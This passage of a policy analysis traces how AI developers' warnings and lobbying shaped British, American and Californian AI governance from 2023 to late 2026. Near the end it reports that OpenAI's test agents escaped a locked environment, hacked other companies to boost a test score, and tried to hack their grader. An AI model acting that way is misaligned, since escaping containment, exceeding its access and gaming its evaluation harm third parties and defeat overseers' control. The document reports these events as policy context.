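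The warnings may therefore explain why the government directed the £100 million towards testing dangerous models, but not why it committed the money. But the April announcement had already promised work on safety, partly so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it. Hogarth had published a warning in the Financial Times that month, under a headline about slowing the race to "God-like AI". Ministers may have chosen him because the warnings had alarmed them, or because he was a well-known investor who understood the industry.

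In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, five months after the extinction statement was released, Sunak attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" (Jersey Evening Post, 2023) and repeated its demand. He also announced the institute in the speech, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023).

The quotation shows that the statement was useful to Sunak, but not that it changed his mind. His summit was six days away, and an endorsement from famous scientists made it look necessary. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He could use the statement to justify a summit and an institute without having to support a law. The next government promised binding requirements but has yet to publish a bill.

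The warnings as a whole plausibly led to the summit. Sunak announced it eight days after the extinction statement, but the official summary of his meeting with the developers had already described AI safety as an international endeavour that Britain was well placed to lead. The developers' private conversations with ministers may have influenced the decision more than their public statement did, but outsiders have no record of those conversations beyond that summary.

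### The White House commitments and Bletchley

American officials were also in contact with the developers before the best-known warnings. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other technology chiefs had gone to the White House earlier in May because of worries about chatbots spreading falsehoods, violating copyright and upending jobs. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced eight voluntary commitments, including to have outside experts test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

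Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than any already available, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them. The promises also partly described what companies already did. Altman had told the Senate in May that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, with outside help, before releasing it. The commitments made such practices public and extended them to less careful companies, but they probably changed OpenAI's conduct less than that of some others.

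Biden's executive order of 30 October went further. It required developers to tell the government when they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power, and to share the results of safety tests. Altman had told the Senate that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models to regulate, though he thought one based on capabilities would be more accurate. The pause letter and academics had also called for governments to track large amounts of computing power, so the order's resemblance to Altman's answer is weak evidence that he influenced it.

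The administration had other reasons to worry. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and had heard how software could clone a voice. The president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about.

At Bletchley Park, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it imposed no duties. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, made a voluntary agreement with several developers that governments should help to test new models before and after release. Britain launched its AI safety institute at the summit, and the United States announced one too.

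The summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. As with Australia's expert group, this gave an official role to someone who had spoken publicly from outside government.

### Altman's licensing agency

Altman's testimony of 16 May contained the most specific remedy that a developer proposed that year. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records Senator John Kennedy asking each witness what rules he or she would make if put in charge. Altman gave three:

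1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. It would set safety standards, with tests that a model had to pass before release. One would check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should require a licence, Altman suggested those that could manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for small companies, researchers and open-source projects. Officials could have begun drafting rules from this proposal because it specified who needed a licence and who would enforce the requirement, although it gave no date and left the exact threshold to others.

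Several senators liked Altman's proposal. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to a nuclear power station, which nobody may build without a licence. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". Pillsbury, a law firm, lists Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal agency. Altman had not converted all of them, since Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before and was already planning to reintroduce it.

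Several people at the hearing raised objections. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, enforced mostly by existing agencies. When Booker pressed her, she accepted that a specialised agency might eventually be necessary. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and preferred to let people sue. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific staff. Mazie Hirono could not see how a licence would work for a technology with so many uses.

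The senators were much less interested in a pause. Blumenthal said that the rest of the world would not wait, and Booker pointed out that nobody could enforce one. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length, preferring audits and safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic. He said he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

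Licensing made some progress after the hearing. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that included licences from an independent oversight body. Hawley supported such a body despite his worry about capture, but he and Blumenthal also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue. Their framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a licence, whereas Altman had told Hirono that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today".

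The framework was an outline, and Congress did not turn it into law. In May 2024, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, published a "roadmap" for AI policy. The group recommended much more spending on research, left most questions of regulation to committees, and did not propose a licensing agency. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he took office in January 2025.

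Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much it would harm America in the race with China to copy Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework instead of separate rules from each state, as OpenAI had requested two months earlier in its submission on the AI Action Plan.

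Cruz's question was loaded, since few witnesses would defend something described as heavy-handed. In principle, Altman could have opposed a broad European system while favouring a narrow licence for the most dangerous models. But prior approval was the central feature of his 2023 proposal, and he did not defend even a narrow version of it. In February 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The threshold Altman had suggested to Ossoff concerned new biological agents, but the reported risk was close enough to it to make a licence more relevant than in 2023.

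The licensing proposal reached "answered" on the four-step scale at the hearing, but it never changed a law. By the second hearing, OpenAI's chief executive was arguing against prior approval, so Congress did not have to resist a determined campaign by the company for licensing.

### What OpenAI asked European officials for

OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter treatment before Altman asked Congress for regulation. On 20 June 2023, Time magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules, including a paper OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The draft put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, and some lawmakers wanted that category to cover general-purpose models. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people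 could use it in high-risk ways.

The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 set separate duties for companies that made general-purpose models, rather than automatically treating the models as high-risk. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment, so the documents cannot show whose argument succeeded. OpenAI told Time that it had given the paper to officials at their request and that it supported the EU's aims.

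This lobbying does not directly contradict Altman's testimony. He asked the Senate for strict rules on future models with dangerous abilities, and OpenAI asked Europe not to apply strict rules to GPT-3. A company could sincerely hold both positions, but each would have left OpenAI's existing products largely free of new obligations. On 24 May, the day he met Sunak, Altman told an audience in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. His public support for regulation was stronger when the rules were hypothetical than when they had been drafted.

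### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics suspected that developers wanted rules their rivals could not meet. A large company can afford lawyers and months of testing that a start-up may not be able to pay for. At the hearing, Marcus warned of regulation that would resemble greenwashing and "keep out the little players". The pause letter raised a similar suspicion because Elon Musk, one of its most famous signatories, had incorporated a competing AI company less than two weeks before the letter's date.

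Some evidence counts against this explanation of Altman's proposal. He asked for exemptions for smaller companies, and said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. More importantly, a company that wanted licensing in order to shut out competitors would have had good reason to keep asking for it, but OpenAI asked for lighter rules in Europe and later argued against prior approval in America.

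A weaker version of the objection, that even a sincere warning can bring a company goodwill, is harder to dismiss. Asking for regulation made Altman popular with senators who had spent years fighting social media companies. It also carried little risk for him, since there was no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, as Fortune reported on the day of the hearing. Marcus, who was sitting beside Altman, said that Altman's fear was obviously sincere, and it may have been.

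Other critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. The pause letter's first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who objected within days that the letter described imaginary future minds and neglected the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data and the concentration of power. In October, Computer Weekly reported similar criticism from a panel at the Royal Society. The panel included Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published its models openly and so had its own reasons to dislike rules on "frontier" risk.

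The warnings also acknowledged present harms. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before losing control of civilisation, and the press release for the extinction statement described addressing harm that people were already suffering as crucial. However, the sentence that was widely quoted mentioned no AI risk other than extinction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such warnings displace other worries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance and randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its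 benefits. Participants then rated how much various dangers worried them.

Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation stayed high. This suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. Participants in all the groups worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

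These experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make ordinary people forget about discrimination or fraud. But participants read only a few headlines rather than months of coverage, and the experiments measured the public's concern, not ministers' attention. It is harder for ministers to cover both dangers in a two-day summit than for a person to worry about both.

Evidence about governments is more mixed. At the Senate hearing, two weeks before the extinction statement, senators asked mostly about elections, copyright, local news and children, and Altman said it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks. Biden's executive order covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as the most powerful models. Britain's summit was much narrower. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter, coordinated by Connected by Data, the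 Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, complaining that the summit had excluded the communities and workers most affected by AI.

The British summit's narrow programme does not show that the warnings prevented a law against present harms. As Rappler notes, Britain had said in March 2023 that it would split responsibility for governing AI. It planned to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new one, and had been preparing that plan since long before the letters. The warnings probably used some of ministers' time and the taskforce's money, but much of that money might otherwise have gone into promoting AI use rather than protecting people from it.

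### Why governments built institutes instead of a regulator

The table uses the pause letter's demands to compare the kinds of measure that Britain and the United States did and did not adopt up to the 2025 hearing.

| What the letter asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| A pause, or a government moratorium | Neither |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | Institutes that test models but cannot regulate them |
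| Oversight of powerful models and computing power | An American duty to report, which lasted until January 2025 |
| Ways to identify AI-generated content | Voluntary promises by developers |
| Independent auditing and certification | Voluntary testing, with no certificate required for release |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | No general law |
| Public money for safety research | Funding through the British taskforce and the two institutes |

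Governments adopted measures they could fund, negotiate or order without a new law, though the letter may not have caused even those that match its demands. Sunak could redirect a taskforce that already had a budget, and Biden could bring seven companies to the White House. To require licences, a legislature would have had to define a dangerous model, give an agency power over it and fund the staff to use that power, and the senators disagreed on these points.

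Voluntary measures also suited the developers. Testing by a government institute could reveal faults a company had missed and reassure its customers, but the institute could not stop a release. Governments gained knowledge they would have struggled to get otherwise. Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, was probably the most lasting result of 2023, and its work could later support a law.

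The warnings made it easier for governments to discuss extreme risks without ridicule, and they helped turn a British programme for national competitiveness into one for testing dangerous models. But they gave no one the authority to block a release. When developers again called for a slower pace in 2026, the United States still had no agency that could deny them a licence.

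## California's frontier AI bills and the developers' letters

Congress never voted on a bill based on Altman's licensing proposal, so developers did not have to say which clauses they could accept. They did have to in California, where the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have put legal duties on developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for detailed amendments and got many of them, OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill also by Wiener.

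### What SB 1047 would have required

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while the state's chamber of commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI the year before. The 26-page bill proposed a response to that risk.

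The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further, if they spent more than $10 million and used more than a set amount of computing. A start-up that spent $9 million fine-tuning another company's model would have had no duties as a developer.

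The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if its actions would be a serious crime for a person, and other comparably grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

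A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. **Before training**, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets.
2. **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records of the tests and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
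3. **Every year**, it had to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2026, and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance.
4. **After a safety incident**, such as the theft of a model's weights, it had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

The bill would have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have protected employees and contractors who told the state about dangers.

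If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the developer faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July 2024, with the bill before an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the current version but would if the legislature made the changes it listed. It agreed that frontier developers should publish safety plans and be honest about them. It objected mainly to letting the state decide what the plans must contain and penalise companies before any harm had occurred. It said that its own safety policy had taken its leaders months to write and still proved full of ambiguities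 when first applied to a product. It argued that officials with no experience of building such models might require the wrong precautions.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would choose their own precautions, but a developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that passed. It draws on a bill sponsor's list of the amendments (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

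| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but its main powers went to an existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Partly adopted |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent danger | The large fines required harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could seek a court order for any violation | Mostly adopted |
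| Let the quality of a safety plan count in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Added | Adopted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Dropped | Adopted |
| Drop references to perjury | Dropped | Adopted |
| Set a clear cost threshold for fine-tuning: $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Rejected |
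| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Rejected |
| Limit whistleblower rules to developers' own employees and to breaches of, or false statements about, the safety plan | Kept for contractors and for wider dangers, with fewer duties for contractors' firms | Mostly rejected |
| Remove the catch-all from "critical harm" | Kept | Rejected |

The legislature limited fines slightly more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a company that simply failed to publish a plan. Under the final text, that failure could lead to a court order but not to the percentage fine, unless it had caused harm or imminent danger.

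The evidence that Anthropic's letter influenced the text is unusually strong because Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments took the company's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The clause on the quality of safety plans is the easiest to trace to the letter, since it closely follows the letter's wording. Anthropic falls under "changed the text" on the four-step scale.

Others also asked for changes. Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rule to complaints from start-ups as well as larger companies, and describes the fine-tuning threshold as protection for open-source developers. Members of Congress were pressing for changes too. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but saw "substantial problems" in its basic design.

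### Two letters on the same day

On 21 August, both companies sent letters about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one it had proposed, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought a company like itself could manage the compliance burden. It was still worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous and that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred. Anthropic did not ask Newsom in the letter to sign the bill.

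OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill and did not ask for amendments. The company supported his aim of safe development, but argued that only the federal government had the expertise to deal with threats such as biological weapons. It also objected to a patchwork of state laws, as it would again in its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, and warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

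Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols against weapons risks. But it objected to who would enforce the protocols, and a state senator could not have resolved that by redrafting the bill, so Wiener had nothing in the letter to negotiate over.

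The companies disagreed most directly about Congress. Anthropic accepted that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but feared that Congress would not act in time, because serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. OpenAI saw signs of federal progress in several bills, the 2023 voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order, which stayed in force for only five more months.

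Like OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### The veto

The Senate gave the bill its final approval by 29 votes to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. Finally, he said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

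In his veto message, Governor Newsom explicitly rejected OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and he thought a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He was closer to OpenAI's letter on the economy, noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California and warning against curtailing innovation. Many other opponents, including members of Congress, had made the same point.

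Neither company's letter raised Newsom's objection to the size threshold. Anthropic had considered it a strength of the bill that smaller developers would be largely exempt. Taken literally, Newsom's objection is an argument for a law that covers more companies. His point about risky settings also fits this bill poorly. It would make sense for software that screens job applicants, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous regardless of which industry its owner sells it to.

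Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the legislature has not done it since 1979. According to CalMatters (2024), legislators usually try again the following session with a bill written to address the governor's objections.

### The expert group and its public feedback

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to provide the analysis he had found missing. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form with five questions (AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group on*). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June.

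The group received just over 60 submissions, and academics, businesses and civil society organisations each sent at least a quarter. This was a consultation of specialists, and a small one for the country's most populous state, although the governor's office referred to "robust public participation" in its announcement (Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws, Governor Newsom taps the* (2025)).

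The final report has a chapter that summarises criticisms of each part of the draft and lists what changed. The White House did not give those who commented on its AI Action Plan a comparable response. Many commenters on the California draft discussed thresholds based on computing power, for example. Some considered them necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. The group strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone. It also added a passage on constitutional free-speech challenges to compulsory disclosure, a discussion of protection for whistleblowers who are not employees, and a warning that too many incident reports could hide the important ones.

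But Bommasani and colleagues do not link particular changes to particular comments. They attribute the revisions to a combination of feedback, further review and the pace of the technology. They say they disagree with many of the criticisms, but mostly do not explain why. A commenter could therefore tell that the group had heard a point, and sometimes that the text had changed in line with it, but seldom whether the comment had caused the change.

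The report took no position on any bill. It argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would make developers publish what they know about their models, since they know the most, and let outsiders check it. It recommended public information about safety and testing, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and incident reporting that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised against using computing power as the only test of who should be covered. It also considered thresholds based on company size generally undesirable, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build an influential model.

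### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. It then contained little beyond whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers, both of which had been in SB 1047. In July, weeks after the group's final report, he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
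|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow one, with the precautions largely up to the company |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
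| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Audits | Every year | None, but large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must check large customers' identity | No duties |
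| Fines | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |

SB 53 follows much of the working group's advice. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, protects whistleblowers, and lets developers and the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The timing suggests that the report helped bring these provisions back. But most of them had been in SB 1047, so the group probably contributed legitimacy more than new ideas.

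SB 53 departs from the report on two important points. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party assessment "essential", but the law does not require it. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, and the final version dropped them. The law also combines a computing threshold with a test of company revenue, the kind of measure the group had advised against.

That threshold casts doubt on Newsom's first reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was that the bill covered only the largest models. The main duties in the law he later signed also fall only on the largest companies. It seems likely that he had objected more to the burden of SB 1047's duties than to their scope, though he may instead have changed his mind about thresholds.

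Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The law's provision is narrower and lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting.

### Auditors return in 2026

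In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Both concern outside scrutiny of AI, the main omission from SB 53. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers who earned a certificate some protection in court. Anthropic had mentioned "a system of private regulators" in its August 2024 letter as one way to make companies take safety plans seriously.

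AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. It addresses a concern that commenters had raised with the working group, that AI evaluation was immature and had no agreed standards. The registry helps companies and courts find out who is qualified, but it does not by itself require developers to hire an auditor, which SB 1047 would have done.

OpenAI's support for these bills is a change from 2024, when it argued that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. It may now accept state regulation, or it may just find these bills less objectionable than SB 1047.

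### Workable law or weaker law?

Wiener described the changes he accepted in August 2024 as "very reasonable amendments", but the article that quoted him was headlined *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote, taking advice from Anthropic* (Zeff, 2024).

Good evidence supports Wiener's view. Anthropic knew things that his staff could hardly have known, such as that a training run can last for months and that developers cannot list every test in advance. The amended bill therefore required records of specific tests before release instead of before training. Dropping the pricing rule, which had nothing to do with catastrophes, removed a reason to oppose the bill without reducing safety.

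The limits on enforcement are harder to defend in this way. Anthropic argued that the threat of liability would make companies careful, and that officials who tried to prescribe precautions would probably choose the wrong ones. But deterrence is weakest for the disasters the bill was about. A company that has contributed to mass deaths may be unable to pay the damages, and one that thinks such a disaster unlikely may not be deterred. A regulator that can act early may make mistakes, but it might prevent the harm.

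The concessions may have helped SB 1047 through the legislature, but it did not become law. Several of the requests that failed in 2024 succeeded in SB 53, which has a 15-day reporting period, no identity checks on cloud customers, narrower whistleblower protection and no catch-all in its definition of catastrophe. Anthropic had suggested 15 days, so its letter may have influenced SB 53 a year later. But other companies also wanted a lighter bill, and the letters show only part of the industry's efforts, which now include election spending.

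Some provisions were dropped even though the companies had not asked in writing for their removal. In August 2024, Anthropic called three things essential: published safety plans, incentives to make the plans effective, and as little unnecessary burden as possible. It warned that if companies only had to publish plans, they could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 fines a large developer that breaks its own plan but does little to stop it from writing a weak one. Anthropic still endorsed the bill, which gave the company most of the relief it had asked for in 2024 but left out the liability clause it had proposed in return.

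## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' computers. Over the next few months, employees and heads of the leading developers asked governments to help slow AI development, which the company heads had not asked for in 2023. President Trump rejected a slowdown but signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. Congress debated several bills but had passed none by mid-November. The break-in had alarmed politicians too, so they might have done much of this without the developers' appeals.

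### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents then hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

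In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the break-in injured nobody and did little economic damage. He was worried because the agents had acted as a devoted group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other developers, including his own company, Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after July, including one about an Australian government website.

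### What each appeal asked for

The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day, more than 1,200 people at the leading developers had signed it, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted to be able to slow AI down if that became necessary. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates this request, because they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the statement on the same terms. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's view that the world would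 need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had told the Senate that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous". The two positions are compatible, because a law can bind developers without requiring this approval. National rules would also fit OpenAI's long-standing opposition to state laws.

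Amodei published his essay on 12 September. A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, he argues, because the models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. His other reason for slowing down, besides the break-in, was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps:

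1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes work with embedded government supervisors in a similar way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might get in the way.
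3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes technology chief executives as urging the UN to act. The United States and China are permanent members of the Council, so either could veto a binding resolution.

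Amodei became much more specific on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. An agency could extend the wait to give people time to study each model before it sped up work on the next.

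The table grades these requests by whether a government could have started drafting from them.

| Appeal | Request | Asked of | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 28 July | Develop tools for slowing AI down | US government | Concern, with a general remedy |
| OpenAI, 9 September | Mandatory national safety rules | US government | Concern, with a general remedy |
| Amodei's first step, 12 September | Evaluators with employee-like access | Developers, with governments to require it | Nearly a proposal |
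| Amodei's second step | Shared standards and limits on pace | Developers and democratic governments | Concern, with a general remedy |
| Amodei's third step | Agreements with authoritarian states | Democratic governments | Concern, with a general remedy |
| Altman and Amodei, 23 September | Action by the UN | UN Security Council | Concern |
| Amodei, 30 November | Five principles for a law, including a waiting period | Congress | Proposal, in outline |

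Amodei's first step specified who should do what, but his summary of it included no deadline and named no enforcing agency. The last appeal was the most specific, and it came when the outgoing Congress had only weeks left.

### The president's answer and the accord

The heads of several rival companies supported Amodei in September. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, which would do little about agents that misbehave during testing.

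Trump replied on 14 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his post asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), he also said that the government's existing powers were adequate. Trump rejected the request for a slowdown, so it reached "answered" on the four-step scale.

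Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (That day he also ordered officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page text commits each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Like the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023, it created no legal duties.

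The accord's external auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator but would probably see much less. An auditor could visit once a year to inspect the controls, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators to stay in the company and watch training as it happened. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can make its own arrangements.

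The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which covers half of Amodei's second step. The accord does not include the other half, limits on the pace of progress. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and by late October plaintiffs had sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's only reference to legislation, which says that turning its steps into law "may make sense" later.

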